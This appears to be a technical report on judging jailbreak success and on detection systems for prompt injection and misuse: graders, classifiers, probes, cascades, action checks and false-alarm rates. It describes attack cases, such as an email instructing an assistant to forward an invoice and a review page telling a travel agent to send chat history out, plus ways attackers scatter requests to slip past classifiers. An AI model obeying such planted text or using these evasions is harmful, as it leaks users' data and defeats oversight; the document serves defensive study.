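The comparison favours the classifier, because the answers came from a set that HarmBench's developers assembled to validate it. The three language models were also small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. A stronger model with a better rubric would probably miss fewer successes. Still, the results show that high precision alone is not enough, because Qwen2.5-3B was usually right when it reported a success but missed about 94% of the successful attacks.

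In 2025, MLCommons tested five candidate graders for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. One missed 84.8% of the unsafe answers but wrongly flagged only 1.3% of the safe ones. Another missed 11.4% and wrongly flagged 75.9%. MLCommons chose a third, which missed 17.1% and wrongly flagged 29.7%, because it considered missing unsafe answers worse than flagging safe ones. It acknowledged that this accuracy would not be acceptable for version 1.0.

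Schwinn and colleagues report the most pessimistic results. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four specialised graders were only slightly more accurate than chance. Combining their verdicts did not solve the problem, and on some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

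The near-chance accuracy was measured on unusually difficult cases and does not apply to a normal mixture of answers. To save money, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT's grader had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that are easy to grade.

Even so, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. (The paper gives this percentage as the share that were harmless, but its counts imply it is the share that were harmful.) This seems hard to reconcile with the close agreement that Souly and colleagues found. The number of attempts may partly explain the difference, since one of the attacks tried up to 10,000 times per request. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful and a grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 100 harmless answers and at most 10 harmful ones.

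False successes matter even more when a single flagged answer is enough to count the whole request as broken. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* demonstrates this distortion with a test that sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times. Phrase matching flagged at least one success for every request. The rubric did so for 50% of requests, and a researcher who read the answers informally did so for about 42%.

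### Why accuracy varies by attack family

An attack can change the form of the answer as well as the question. The model may answer a request written in code with more code, or put harmful content into dialogue when the attacker asks for a scene in a play. A grader trained on plain English answers may miss harmful content in either form, which could make the attack look weaker than it is. An attack that confuses the model can look stronger than it is, because the model's strange answers may not contain a refusal that the grader recognises.

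Results from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggest that no grader is consistently strict. Each attack below had 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models).

| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scene | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The classifier counted far more translation attacks as successful than the rubric did, and far fewer fiction and persuasion attacks. A developer using the classifier would probably work on translation first, whereas one using the rubric would start with persuasion. The study had no independent human labels for the answers, so the figures alone can't show which grader was right. The models were also small, and two were several years old.

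Erez and colleagues found similar disagreements in Garak. They graded the same answers twice, once with its default graders and once with a language model. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the two verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in another, so an average across categories would be a poor guide to any one of them.

The grader also needs the right version of the request. Hong and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier could give the same answer a different verdict when the request text supplied with it changed. MLCommons gives its grader the original seed prompt for context, even when the model received a disguised version. The grader then at least compares the answer with what the attacker wanted.

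In February 2026, Maple and colleagues decided not to publish comparative results with version 0.7 of the MLCommons work because they had not measured the grader's reliability for each attack family. They could not tell from its overall accuracy whether a low success rate meant that models had resisted an attack or that the grader had failed to recognise harmful answers. They made reliability for each family one of the criteria for the next benchmark, and MLCommons (2026) advised other benchmark builders to do the same.

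The decision delayed information that developers could have used, but it was reasonable. The new taxonomy was mainly meant to compare attack families, and those comparisons are especially easy to distort if the grader scores some forms of answer more accurately than others.

### Correcting a success rate for grader errors

If testers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true success rate. Besides sensitivity, they need *specificity*, the share of failed attacks that the grader correctly marks as failures. The observed rate combines real successes that the grader caught with failures that it wrongly counted:

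observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and marks 12% of attacks as successful. The estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 ÷ 0.85, which is about 8.2%. In a test of 1,000 attacks, about 82 succeeded. The grader correctly marked 74 of them as successful and wrongly marked 46 failed attacks as successful, for a total of 120.

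Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the grader's precision. Here precision is 74 out of 120, or about 62%, which gives a corrected rate of 7.4%. This removes the false successes but ignores the eight real successes that the grader missed. Precision also falls when real successes become rarer, even if the grader is unchanged, so precision measured on one set of answers may not apply to another.

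The fuller formula works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity apply to the model under test. Suppose a second model has an observed rate of 10%. If testers correct it using the grader's error rates on the first model, they get 5.9%, and the second model looks safer than the first. But if the second model refuses in short, standard sentences, the grader's specificity on its answers might be 99%. Its true rate would then be about 10.1%, making it more vulnerable than the first.

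A grader's accuracy can vary with the model being graded. Schwinn and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests, compared with up to 58% for a larger Gemma model. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that a GPT-based grader agreed with people especially poorly on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. With two newer graders, the attack success rates for two of these models differed by about 30%.

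A grader's error rates can mislead when they are measured on one kind of answer and applied to another, as the version 0.5 results from MLCommons show. The chosen grader had a sensitivity of 82.9% and a specificity of 70.3%, measured on a set built from attack prompts. On plain requests, it marked an average of 20.1% of the models' answers unsafe. Correcting that figure for the grader's error rates gives a true rate of about −18%, which is impossible. A grader that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers should mark at least that share unsafe, even for a perfectly safe model. Most likely, the grader wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers on plain requests than on attacks. If so, its errors also exaggerated the difference in unsafe answers between the two.

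Testers could measure the grader's error rates separately for each model and attack, but small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 50 failed attacks per combination, an estimated specificity of 95% could easily be wrong by six percentage points. If the true specificity were 89%, the corrected rate in the first example would fall from 8.2% to 1.3%.

When successes are rare, testers can instead check every answer that the grader flags. In the first example, they would read 120 answers rather than 1,000 and could remove all 46 false successes. They would still need to check a sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many successes the grader missed.

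## How a detection system processes a request

A detector usually has to produce a result while a user is waiting, often before the model has begun to answer, whereas a grader can review a finished answer more than once. Developers therefore combine several checks that use different inputs and very different amounts of computation.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's latest invoice to an outside address. The user's request is harmless, so the first chance to detect the attack comes when the assistant opens the stranger's email. The stages below show how a system with every common check would handle that email and whatever the model does after reading it. Many products need only a few of these stages.

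| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normalisation | Raw text | The same text in a standard form | Almost none |
| Pattern rules | Standardised text | Match or no match | Almost none |
| Small input classifier | A few hundred tokens at a time | A score from 0 to 1 | Tens of milliseconds |
| Guard model | The text, its context and a written policy | A label or score | An extra call to a language model |
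| Probe | The main model's activations | A score at every token | Almost none, as the model has already computed the activations |
| Output screening | The answer so far, sometimes with the request | A running score | Rises with the length of the answer |
| Action check | The user's task and the agent's tool calls | Confidence that an action does not serve the task | Often a second or more per check |
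| Later review | Finished conversations | A priority for human reviewers | No delay for the user, but staff time |

### Checks on the incoming text

The system first normalises the text, because the stranger might have put invisible characters inside the word "forward" or swapped some letters for identical-looking ones from another alphabet. It removes or replaces such characters and may decode common encodings, so that the text given to later checks roughly matches the model's interpretation. Careless normalisation can damage ordinary text, because Persian spelling and some emoji depend on invisible characters.

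Pattern rules then search the text for set phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting agents, which lets developers add their own rules. A new rule can be written and stop exact copies of an attack within hours, but it will miss a paraphrase and will flag a security newsletter that quotes the phrase.

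A small classifier learns its patterns from examples instead. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both are tiny for language models. According to the model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, they read at most 512 tokens at once, so a developer would have to split a 2,000-token email into four pieces and scan them in parallel. Meta also changed how the classifier divides text into tokens, to make it harder to disguise an attack with extra spaces or broken-up words. In an example from Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, a harmless input gets a score of 0.0 and the decision "allow", while an attack gets 0.95 and "block".

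Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. A plain request for something dangerous should therefore pass. The stranger's email might pass too, if it politely asks for the invoice without mentioning other instructions. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful.

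In Meta's private test of English jailbreaks, which used datasets different from the training data, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The larger version took 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, and the smaller one took 19.3. On AgentDojo, the simulated workspace for testing agents, the larger version prevented 81.2% of attacks and the smaller one 78.4%, at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. The AgentDojo figures are probably the better guide for an email assistant, because the attacks in that test are instructions planted in tool outputs.

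Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a service for developers on its Azure cloud, examines the user's message and any documents separately and reports whether it found an attack in each. Checking them separately is useful because an instruction is normal in a user's message but suspicious in an email that the user only wants summarised.

Microsoft also developed a technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text instead of trying to detect attacks in it. For example, software can insert a special character between all the words of the stranger's email, and the system prompt can tell the model never to follow instructions in text marked that way. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., Microsoft, 2024) reports that the technique cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% in its experiments. The marks are tokens in the same sequence as everything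 else, so the model can still ignore them. The defences in LLMail-Inject, the email attack competition, included Prompt Shields and spotlighting, and some teams got past all the defences combined.

### Guard models and token scores

A guard model is a larger and slower check, often a general language model with a written policy in its instructions. Because it can consider context, it is more likely than a pattern rule to distinguish an attack from a newsletter about attacks. Anthropic runs several such classifiers at once on live conversations, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. Some are specially trained Claude models, and others are Claude models prompted for the task.

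Even a capable guard model may lack the information it needs to judge a request. Anthropic sorts some cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into "prohibited use" and "high-risk dual use". The first category covers actions such as stealing data from a network, which Anthropic forbids even though defenders sometimes simulate them. The second includes writing code that exploits a software flaw, which security professionals do in authorised tests. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a guard model usually has only the user's word for either.

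Most guard models write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the scores, called logits, that a language model gives every possible next token before writing each token. Software can convert these logits into probabilities. SelfGrader instructs a guard model to grade a request from 0 (harmless) to 9 (malicious), then averages the ten digits, weighting each by its probability.

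Suppose the model gives a probability of 60% to the digit 9, 30% to 5 and 10% to 1. The average grade is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.0. A written verdict would probably have been just "9", with no sign of the model's doubt. SelfGrader then has the model grade the same request for how benign it is, and combines the two grades:

score = ½ × maliciousness + ½ × (9 − benignness)

If the benignness grade is 3.0, the score is ½ × 7.0 + ½ × 6.0 = 6.5. With a threshold of 5, the system would block the request. The second grade helps correct for a model's tendency to choose high numbers. If that tendency adds one point to both grades, the errors cancel.

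SelfGrader needs no new training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues put graded examples in the guard model's instructions to show what each part of the scale means, and they use only the first token of each reply, which keeps the delay short. They report strong resistance to attacks with few false positives. But developers can use the method only with a model whose logits they can access. It also can't make up for a guard model's lack of understanding, so if the model mistakes a disguised request for a harmless one, the digits will reflect that mistake.

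### Probes on the main model

A separate guard model has to process the whole text again. A probe avoids this by using the main model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces while it processes a token. When Claude processes a suspicious request, according to Anthropic, its activations can show patterns that roughly correspond to "this seems harmful". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score:

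score at a token = σ(weights · activations + constant)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of the model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

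To train a probe, developers need exchanges labeled harmful or harmless. They run the main model on each one, record its activations, and adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The main model does not change. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They took their labels from a larger classifier and found that about a quarter of their examples were enough.

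Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Two exchanges might open with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one might later turn to weapons. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give scores near 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because half of the examples that begin that way are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. The innocent opening then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm incurs a large penalty. This weighting suits a live system, where a single flag can stop an answer.

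During training, the probe's raw scores are also averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger a flag. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which has the same effect and requires storing only one number.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Claude. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. It did worse when it used fewer of the model's layers.

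The probe and the separate classifier also made different mistakes. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used for the test, which normally makes a result look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

A weapons probe would not flag the email about the invoice, because it involves no weapon. One defence in LLMail-Inject was designed for that case. It compared the model's activations before and after the model read an email, looking for signs that the email had changed the task. Such probes work only for operators with access to the model's internals, and developers have to train new ones when they replace the model.

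### Screening the answer as it is written

A request can pass every input check and still produce an answer that is easy to recognise as harmful. Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), therefore used two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop the answer partway through. The input classifier could also catch attempts to evade the output classifier.

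The name refers to a written "constitution" that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Anthropic used language models to generate training examples from this list, altered the examples to make them more varied, and added many harmless inputs and outputs. To cover a new threat, it could revise the constitution and generate more examples. The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic, which, according to Cunningham and colleagues, limited its practical use.

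A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content, because the answer may use innocuous names for dangerous substances and make sense only to someone who has read the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could also scatter a request through harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it and the model put it back together. Such disguises tend to make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less.

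Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*. It reads the request first, then reads the answer alongside the request, a batch of tokens at a time. A request scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it in its answer. The new classifier took about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model had to read the answer.

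Stopping an answer halfway also has a downside for the user, who may already have read the first part. A developer could hold back the text until the check is complete, but then every user would have to wait.

### The cascade

A detection system becomes much cheaper if its most expensive check runs only on doubtful cases. In a *cascade*, a cheap check examines everything and passes anything suspicious to a costlier one. The average cost per request is:

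average cost = cost of cheap check + share passed on × cost of expensive check

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of computation per request, the second uses 50, and the first sends 4% of requests to the second. The average is 1 + 0.04 × 50 = 3 units per request, compared with 50 for running the second check on everything. If the first check sent 20% of requests to the second, the average would rise to 11.

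The average delay is calculated in the same way, but it is less informative. If the two checks take 5 and 500 milliseconds, the average is 25 milliseconds, even though 96% of users wait 5 milliseconds and the rest wait 505.

The first check can raise many false alarms because the second can clear them. Anthropic compares this to passing a question to a manager instead of refusing it. But an attack that the first check misses never reaches the second. If the first check sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Developers therefore set the first check's threshold low and accept the extra computation.

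Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade from two exchange classifiers, one using about a third as much compute as the other. The smaller one checked every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Measured relative to the larger classifier's compute, the first stage used 0.33 per exchange and the second used 0.10, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier it replaced. More than half of that improvement came from an update to the larger classifier, which already used three times less compute on its own, rather than from the cascade.

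The next version replaced the first stage with a probe, which requires almost no extra compute. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two results, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic tried this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the classifier and 500 would end in a refusal.

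| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

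A serious weakness here means an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The fall in computation is clear, but the evidence for a fall in refusals is weaker than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. However, their own rebuilt version of the 2025 system refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

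The figures for weaknesses come from very small counts. At the rate in the first row, testers would find about four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none by chance roughly 12% of the time. The final system's resistance to universal jailbreaks is more impressive, since nobody found one in about 1,700 hours of paid attempts. However, paid attempts on the earlier cascade also found none, and experts outside the payment scheme later broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

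OpenAI has used a cascade with a different first stage, a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation is about biology. A topic is easier to define than an attack, but a topic filter also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the second stage.

### Judging an agent's actions

The stages so far mostly check whether text looks like an attack or contains forbidden material. For an agent, a system can instead check whether an action serves the user's task. The two approaches fail in different cases. If the stranger's sentence is polite and ordinary, a text classifier may give it a low score, but an action check could still catch the attack because forwarding an invoice has nothing to do with summarising messages. The text classifier may also raise a false alarm on the security newsletter, while an action check would find only the summary the user requested.

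LlamaFirewall combines the two. Its action check, AlignmentCheck, is a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls and compares them with the user's stated objective. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, it reads the whole record of the agent's work because some injections look harmless in isolation. A third component, CodeShield, scans the agent's code for security flaws, including those copied from non-malicious websites.

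Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* follows an attack on a travel-planning agent through these checks. A user asks for a beach holiday on a budget, and the agent opens a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside server. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page first. If it detects the attack, the system drops the page before the agent reads it. If it misses the attack, the agent may begin to summarise the chat history. AlignmentCheck should then detect that the agent has stopped planning a holiday, and halt it before it contacts the server.

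According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article about the release, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. The article also reports a 3.3% rate with Prompt Guard 2, but from a separate comparison with competing text classifiers, so it doesn't show how much each component contributed to the 1.7%. In a private test, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks at a 2.5% false-positive rate. Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck experimental, although Meta already used LlamaFirewall in its own products.

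OpenAI offers developers a similar check that runs before each tool call and again on the data the tool returns. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. If the agent calls a weather tool, the check might return a confidence of 0.1 that the action is out of place, below a threshold of 0.7. The confidence would exceed the threshold if the agent called a tool that wires money, or if the weather data included the user's bank balance.

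At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's check had 98.6% recall with its default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and zero recall with the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The test used 1,000 artificial conversations, half of them containing a fault, and the faults seem fairly obvious. In one, an agent that should be scheduling a meeting looks up bank accounts. A real attacker would try to choose an action closer to the task.

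The checks also add considerable delay. The default model took a median of about 1.5 seconds per check, and one check in twenty took more than 2.5 seconds. An agent that makes ten tool calls, with a check before and after each, would spend about 30 seconds on checks. A developer could save time by skipping the checks for tools that only read public information, but what those tools return would then go unchecked.

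Action checks also depend on a clear task. "Summarise my unread messages" rules out forwarding an invoice, but "deal with my unread messages" might well include it. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and a planted sentence changes the account number, the payment matches the request but goes to the wrong person. An attack like the kettle recommendation may involve no suspicious action. The checking model may also read the planted text and be misled by it.

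Some of Google's defences for Gemini work without judging whether a text is malicious. In *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Google described classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and extra training on attacks. Google also adds reminders around retrieved content that tell Gemini to keep to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links and blocks images from outside addresses, which an attacker could use to carry private data out of an answer. Gemini asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. The last two measures can limit the damage even when every classifier misses the attack.

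### What happens after a flag

A score has no effect until the developer decides what the system should do with it. The options differ in how much they inconvenience an innocent user and how much they reveal to an attacker.

| Response | What happens in the email example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The assistant refuses to continue | The user loses a harmless summary |
| Answer with a weaker model | A less capable model writes the summary | The answer may be worse, and the planted sentence is still there |
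| Remove the suspect text | The assistant summarises the other messages and says it left one out | A genuine message may go missing |
| Ask the user | The assistant asks whether to forward the invoice | People who see many such questions may approve them without reading |
| Flag for review | The assistant continues, and staff examine the conversation later | The invoice may already be gone |

Removing text and asking the user suit indirect injections, but asking makes little sense for a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

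Passing flagged requests to a weaker model is mainly useful against jailbreaks. The weaker model's answers should be less dangerous if the flag was right and still fairly helpful if it was wrong. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which passes some flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The threshold for flagging can be very low. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and being switched to the weaker model. The question later received a normal answer.

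How much performance users lose depends on the task. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a test of AI agents in which Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the loss. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

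Developers also have to decide whether to tell the user. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective at certain requests about building advanced AI, without notifying users. After an outcry, the company apologised and said such requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as Willison recounts. Hiding the change gives an attacker less to learn from, but an honest user who gets a poor answer won't know why. Reviewing requests later avoids much of this conflict because the answer doesn't change.

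### Review after the conversation

Review after a conversation can use more context than a live check and can reveal patterns across many conversations, such as the same planted sentence in hundreds of inboxes. But it can't undo an action the assistant has already taken, such as forwarding an invoice.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude to detect misuse. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

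The method takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation, and the results are still in temporary storage, called the KV cache. A separate guard model would have to read everything from the start. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the extra computation is under 2%, that users don't see the assessment, and that the assessment does not become part of the later conversation.

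At a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possible misuse, and 94% of those it had rated most urgent. That classifier is itself a language model with detailed instructions, so these percentages measure how often self-assessment agrees with it, not the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches.

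Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 of 10,000 conversations. Self-assessment flags 78 of those and 99 of the other 9,900, which matches the published rates. If 30 of those 99 are harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, they still count as false positives. A harmful conversation that both systems miss does not count against either. Self-assessment's true performance could therefore be better or worse than the published rates. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. At least some of its extra flags must therefore have been correct.

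Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two steps, according to 凤凰网. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Training covered only the assessment at the end of each example, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful messages before it. Claude then practised in simulated conversations and earned rewards for a correct format, the right category of harm and a priority close to the stronger model's. At the same 1% false-positive rate, recall was about 16% for the smallest of four models and 96% for the largest.

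Self-assessment is much less effective when used to block messages live. 凤凰网 reports that live blocking would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can see which messages the system stops and revise them. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background. Each night, the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. In September 2026, this led Anthropic to a group that was using the company's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams.

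Grouping flags in this way requires stored conversations, but some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic released a public test version of a system for these customers in November 2026. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

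## How detectors are scored, and what false alarms cost

Many detectors give each item a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system treats the item as an attack. Suppose an input classifier gives 0.8 to the stranger's email about the invoice and 0.6 to a security newsletter that quotes a similar instruction. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, 0.7 blocks only the attack, and 0.9 lets both through. If the newsletter scored 0.85 instead, no threshold could block the attack without also blocking the newsletter.

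Lowering a detector's threshold can catch more attacks, but it can also raise more false alarms. A developer can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that setting, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of the attacks in the test, and the paper's own detector caught 65.3%. The paper's detector had an advantage because it was trained on other data from the same benchmark.

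### When attacks are rare

Harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks, so even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. The table shows how a detector with 95% recall would classify one million requests, 1,000 of which are attacks.

| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 9% | About 49% |
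| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The third row is the detector's precision:

precision = attacks flagged ÷ (attacks flagged + harmless requests flagged)

Accuracy barely reflects the problem. A detector that never flagged anything would miss all 1,000 attacks and still be 99.9% accurate. Data from the LLMail-Inject email competition is similarly imbalanced. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that only 0.337% of submissions in the second phase succeeded completely, so a program that always predicted failure would be 99.7% accurate.

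The right-hand column of the table is optimistic, because raising the threshold to cut false alarms normally lowers recall. With the 65.3% recall that Jacob and colleagues measured at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the detector would catch 653 attacks, and about 40% of its alarms would be real. With Prompt Guard's 9.4% recall, it would catch 94 attacks, and about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Researchers often summarise a detector with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

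F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 doesn't count the harmless requests a detector correctly lets through, so a detector can't score well just by passing them. But F1 does depend on how common attacks are in the test. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.97 if half the test items are attacks, and 0.16 on the million requests above.

The share of attacks also depends on where the detector runs. Jacob and colleagues point out that a company screening all traffic to its model will see huge numbers of ordinary chatbot conversations, in which users have little reason to inject instructions against themselves. The developer of a single email assistant has fewer harmless messages to screen and can tune the detector to one kind of text.

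### Over-defence

Detectors often react to words that are common in attacks even when the text is harmless, a problem researchers call over-defence. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. A detector from ProtectAI focused on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. The researchers checked the sentences by hand.

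NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. Li and Liu therefore also tested detectors on attacks and on other harmless text.

| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
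| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard passed only three of the 339 sentences, so its high recall came largely from flagging nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 had almost the opposite result, probably because Meta designed it to find harmful content rather than injections.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. To reduce over-defence, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary alone and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it classified as harmless rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it also caught slightly more attacks.

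Some newer guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite, another guard model, went from 1.8% to 10.6%. The rise suggests individual words still influence the verdict, although 10.6% is only 12 sentences. Since these models screen for unsafe content in general, their low rates don't show that they would catch injections.

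A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence that single words can cause false alarms. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting one trigger word into harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, while inserting a comparable neutral word did not. The effect appeared in both separate detectors and models trained to resist injection.

Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may understate the problem in specialised work because its sentences are mostly everyday ones. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics from public datasets, and wrote 600 especially difficult ones themselves. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of the 872 public prompts.

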